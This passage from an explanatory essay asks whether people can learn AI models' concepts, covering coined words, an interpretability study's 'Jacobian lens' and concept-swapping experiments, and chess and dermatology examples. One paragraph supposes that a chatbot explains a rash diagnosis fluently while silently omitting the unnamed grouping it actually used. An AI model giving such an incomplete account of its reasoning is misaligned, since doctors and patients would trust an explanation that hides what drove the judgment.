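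Hewitt and his colleagues accept that a long enough description in English may be able to replace a new word, but say it would be too cumbersome to use. That is a good reason to coin words for concepts that people have already understood. When people haven't yet understood a concept, a new word lets us refer to it, but somebody still has to learn what it means, as the researchers acknowledge.

Another objection is that models are becoming more like us as they improve, so the gap between their concepts and ours will close by itself. The researchers reply that machines better than us at a task are likely to widen it. That may be right, but Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can also outperform people through sheer computing power, using concepts we already have.

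### What a language model can put into words

It would be much easier to learn a chatbot's concepts if we could ask about them. That works only for those of its internal states that can affect what it says about itself. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to separate these states from the rest, mainly in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the difference to that between deciding where to go shopping and adjusting your posture. (The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.)

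Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state would tend to make the model say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the internal state at that layer and h_final is the state just before the model chooses a word. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. They average it over 1,000 prompts and over present and later positions in the text, so that it reflects a general tendency and not one particular sentence. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every item in its vocabulary.

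For example, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, though that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers then split the model's internal pattern for a concept into a combination of a few of these word directions and everything left over. The word part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and before it answered, they swapped one part of the pattern for the matching part from a different sport. Swapping the word part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, though they made both changes equally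 large.

The remaining 93% or so still affects much of what the model does. In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the word part. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

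The 93% figure describes patterns of activity, and many of the features outside the word part seem to be grammar and bookkeeping. It therefore doesn't show that 93% of the model's concepts are beyond words. The model can also put some information into words once someone asks for it. For example, it could break lines of text at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly.

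The lens's main limitation for finding alien concepts is that it searches only for single items in the model's vocabulary, most of which come from human writing. The researchers describe extensions for longer words and phrases. A concept with no word of its own might show up as an odd mixture of familiar words, or not at all. So the lens is good at revealing concepts that could be expressed in our terms, but much less good at revealing others.

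A new word like *good*ₘ doesn't fill this gap yet. The answers used to train the model never contain the word, so the model learns to respond to it but isn't trained to produce it. Hewitt and his colleagues hope that machines will eventually use such words when communicating with us.

Suppose a dermatologist asks a chatbot why it considers a rash serious. The chatbot may give the real reason if it used something like the line width. But if it used a grouping that has no name, it may still answer fluently in terms of redness and itching, and she couldn't tell from the answer alone that it had left something out.

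### Whether a shared core can grow from the machine's side

The grandmasters' scores suggest that people can acquire at least some machine concepts, and are better evidence for this than the experiments on new words. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because the grandmasters already shared many concepts with AlphaZero, the researchers could generate fresh examples at will, and a move's quality is fairly easy to check. Kim points out that in medicine, good doctors disagree about the right answer. A dermatologist who learned a program's way of grouping rashes would need to know whether it helped patients before she could trust it, and finding out might take years.

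Not everyone would have to learn the concept. If dermatologists learned to recognise a new kind of rash from a program's examples and gave it a name, their patients could use the name too, just as Putnam could talk about elms. Much of our medical vocabulary already works this way. But some people must be able to tell when the word applies. If only the program could tell, patients and doctors might still be able to refer to that kind of rash, but nobody would notice if the program began to misidentify it.
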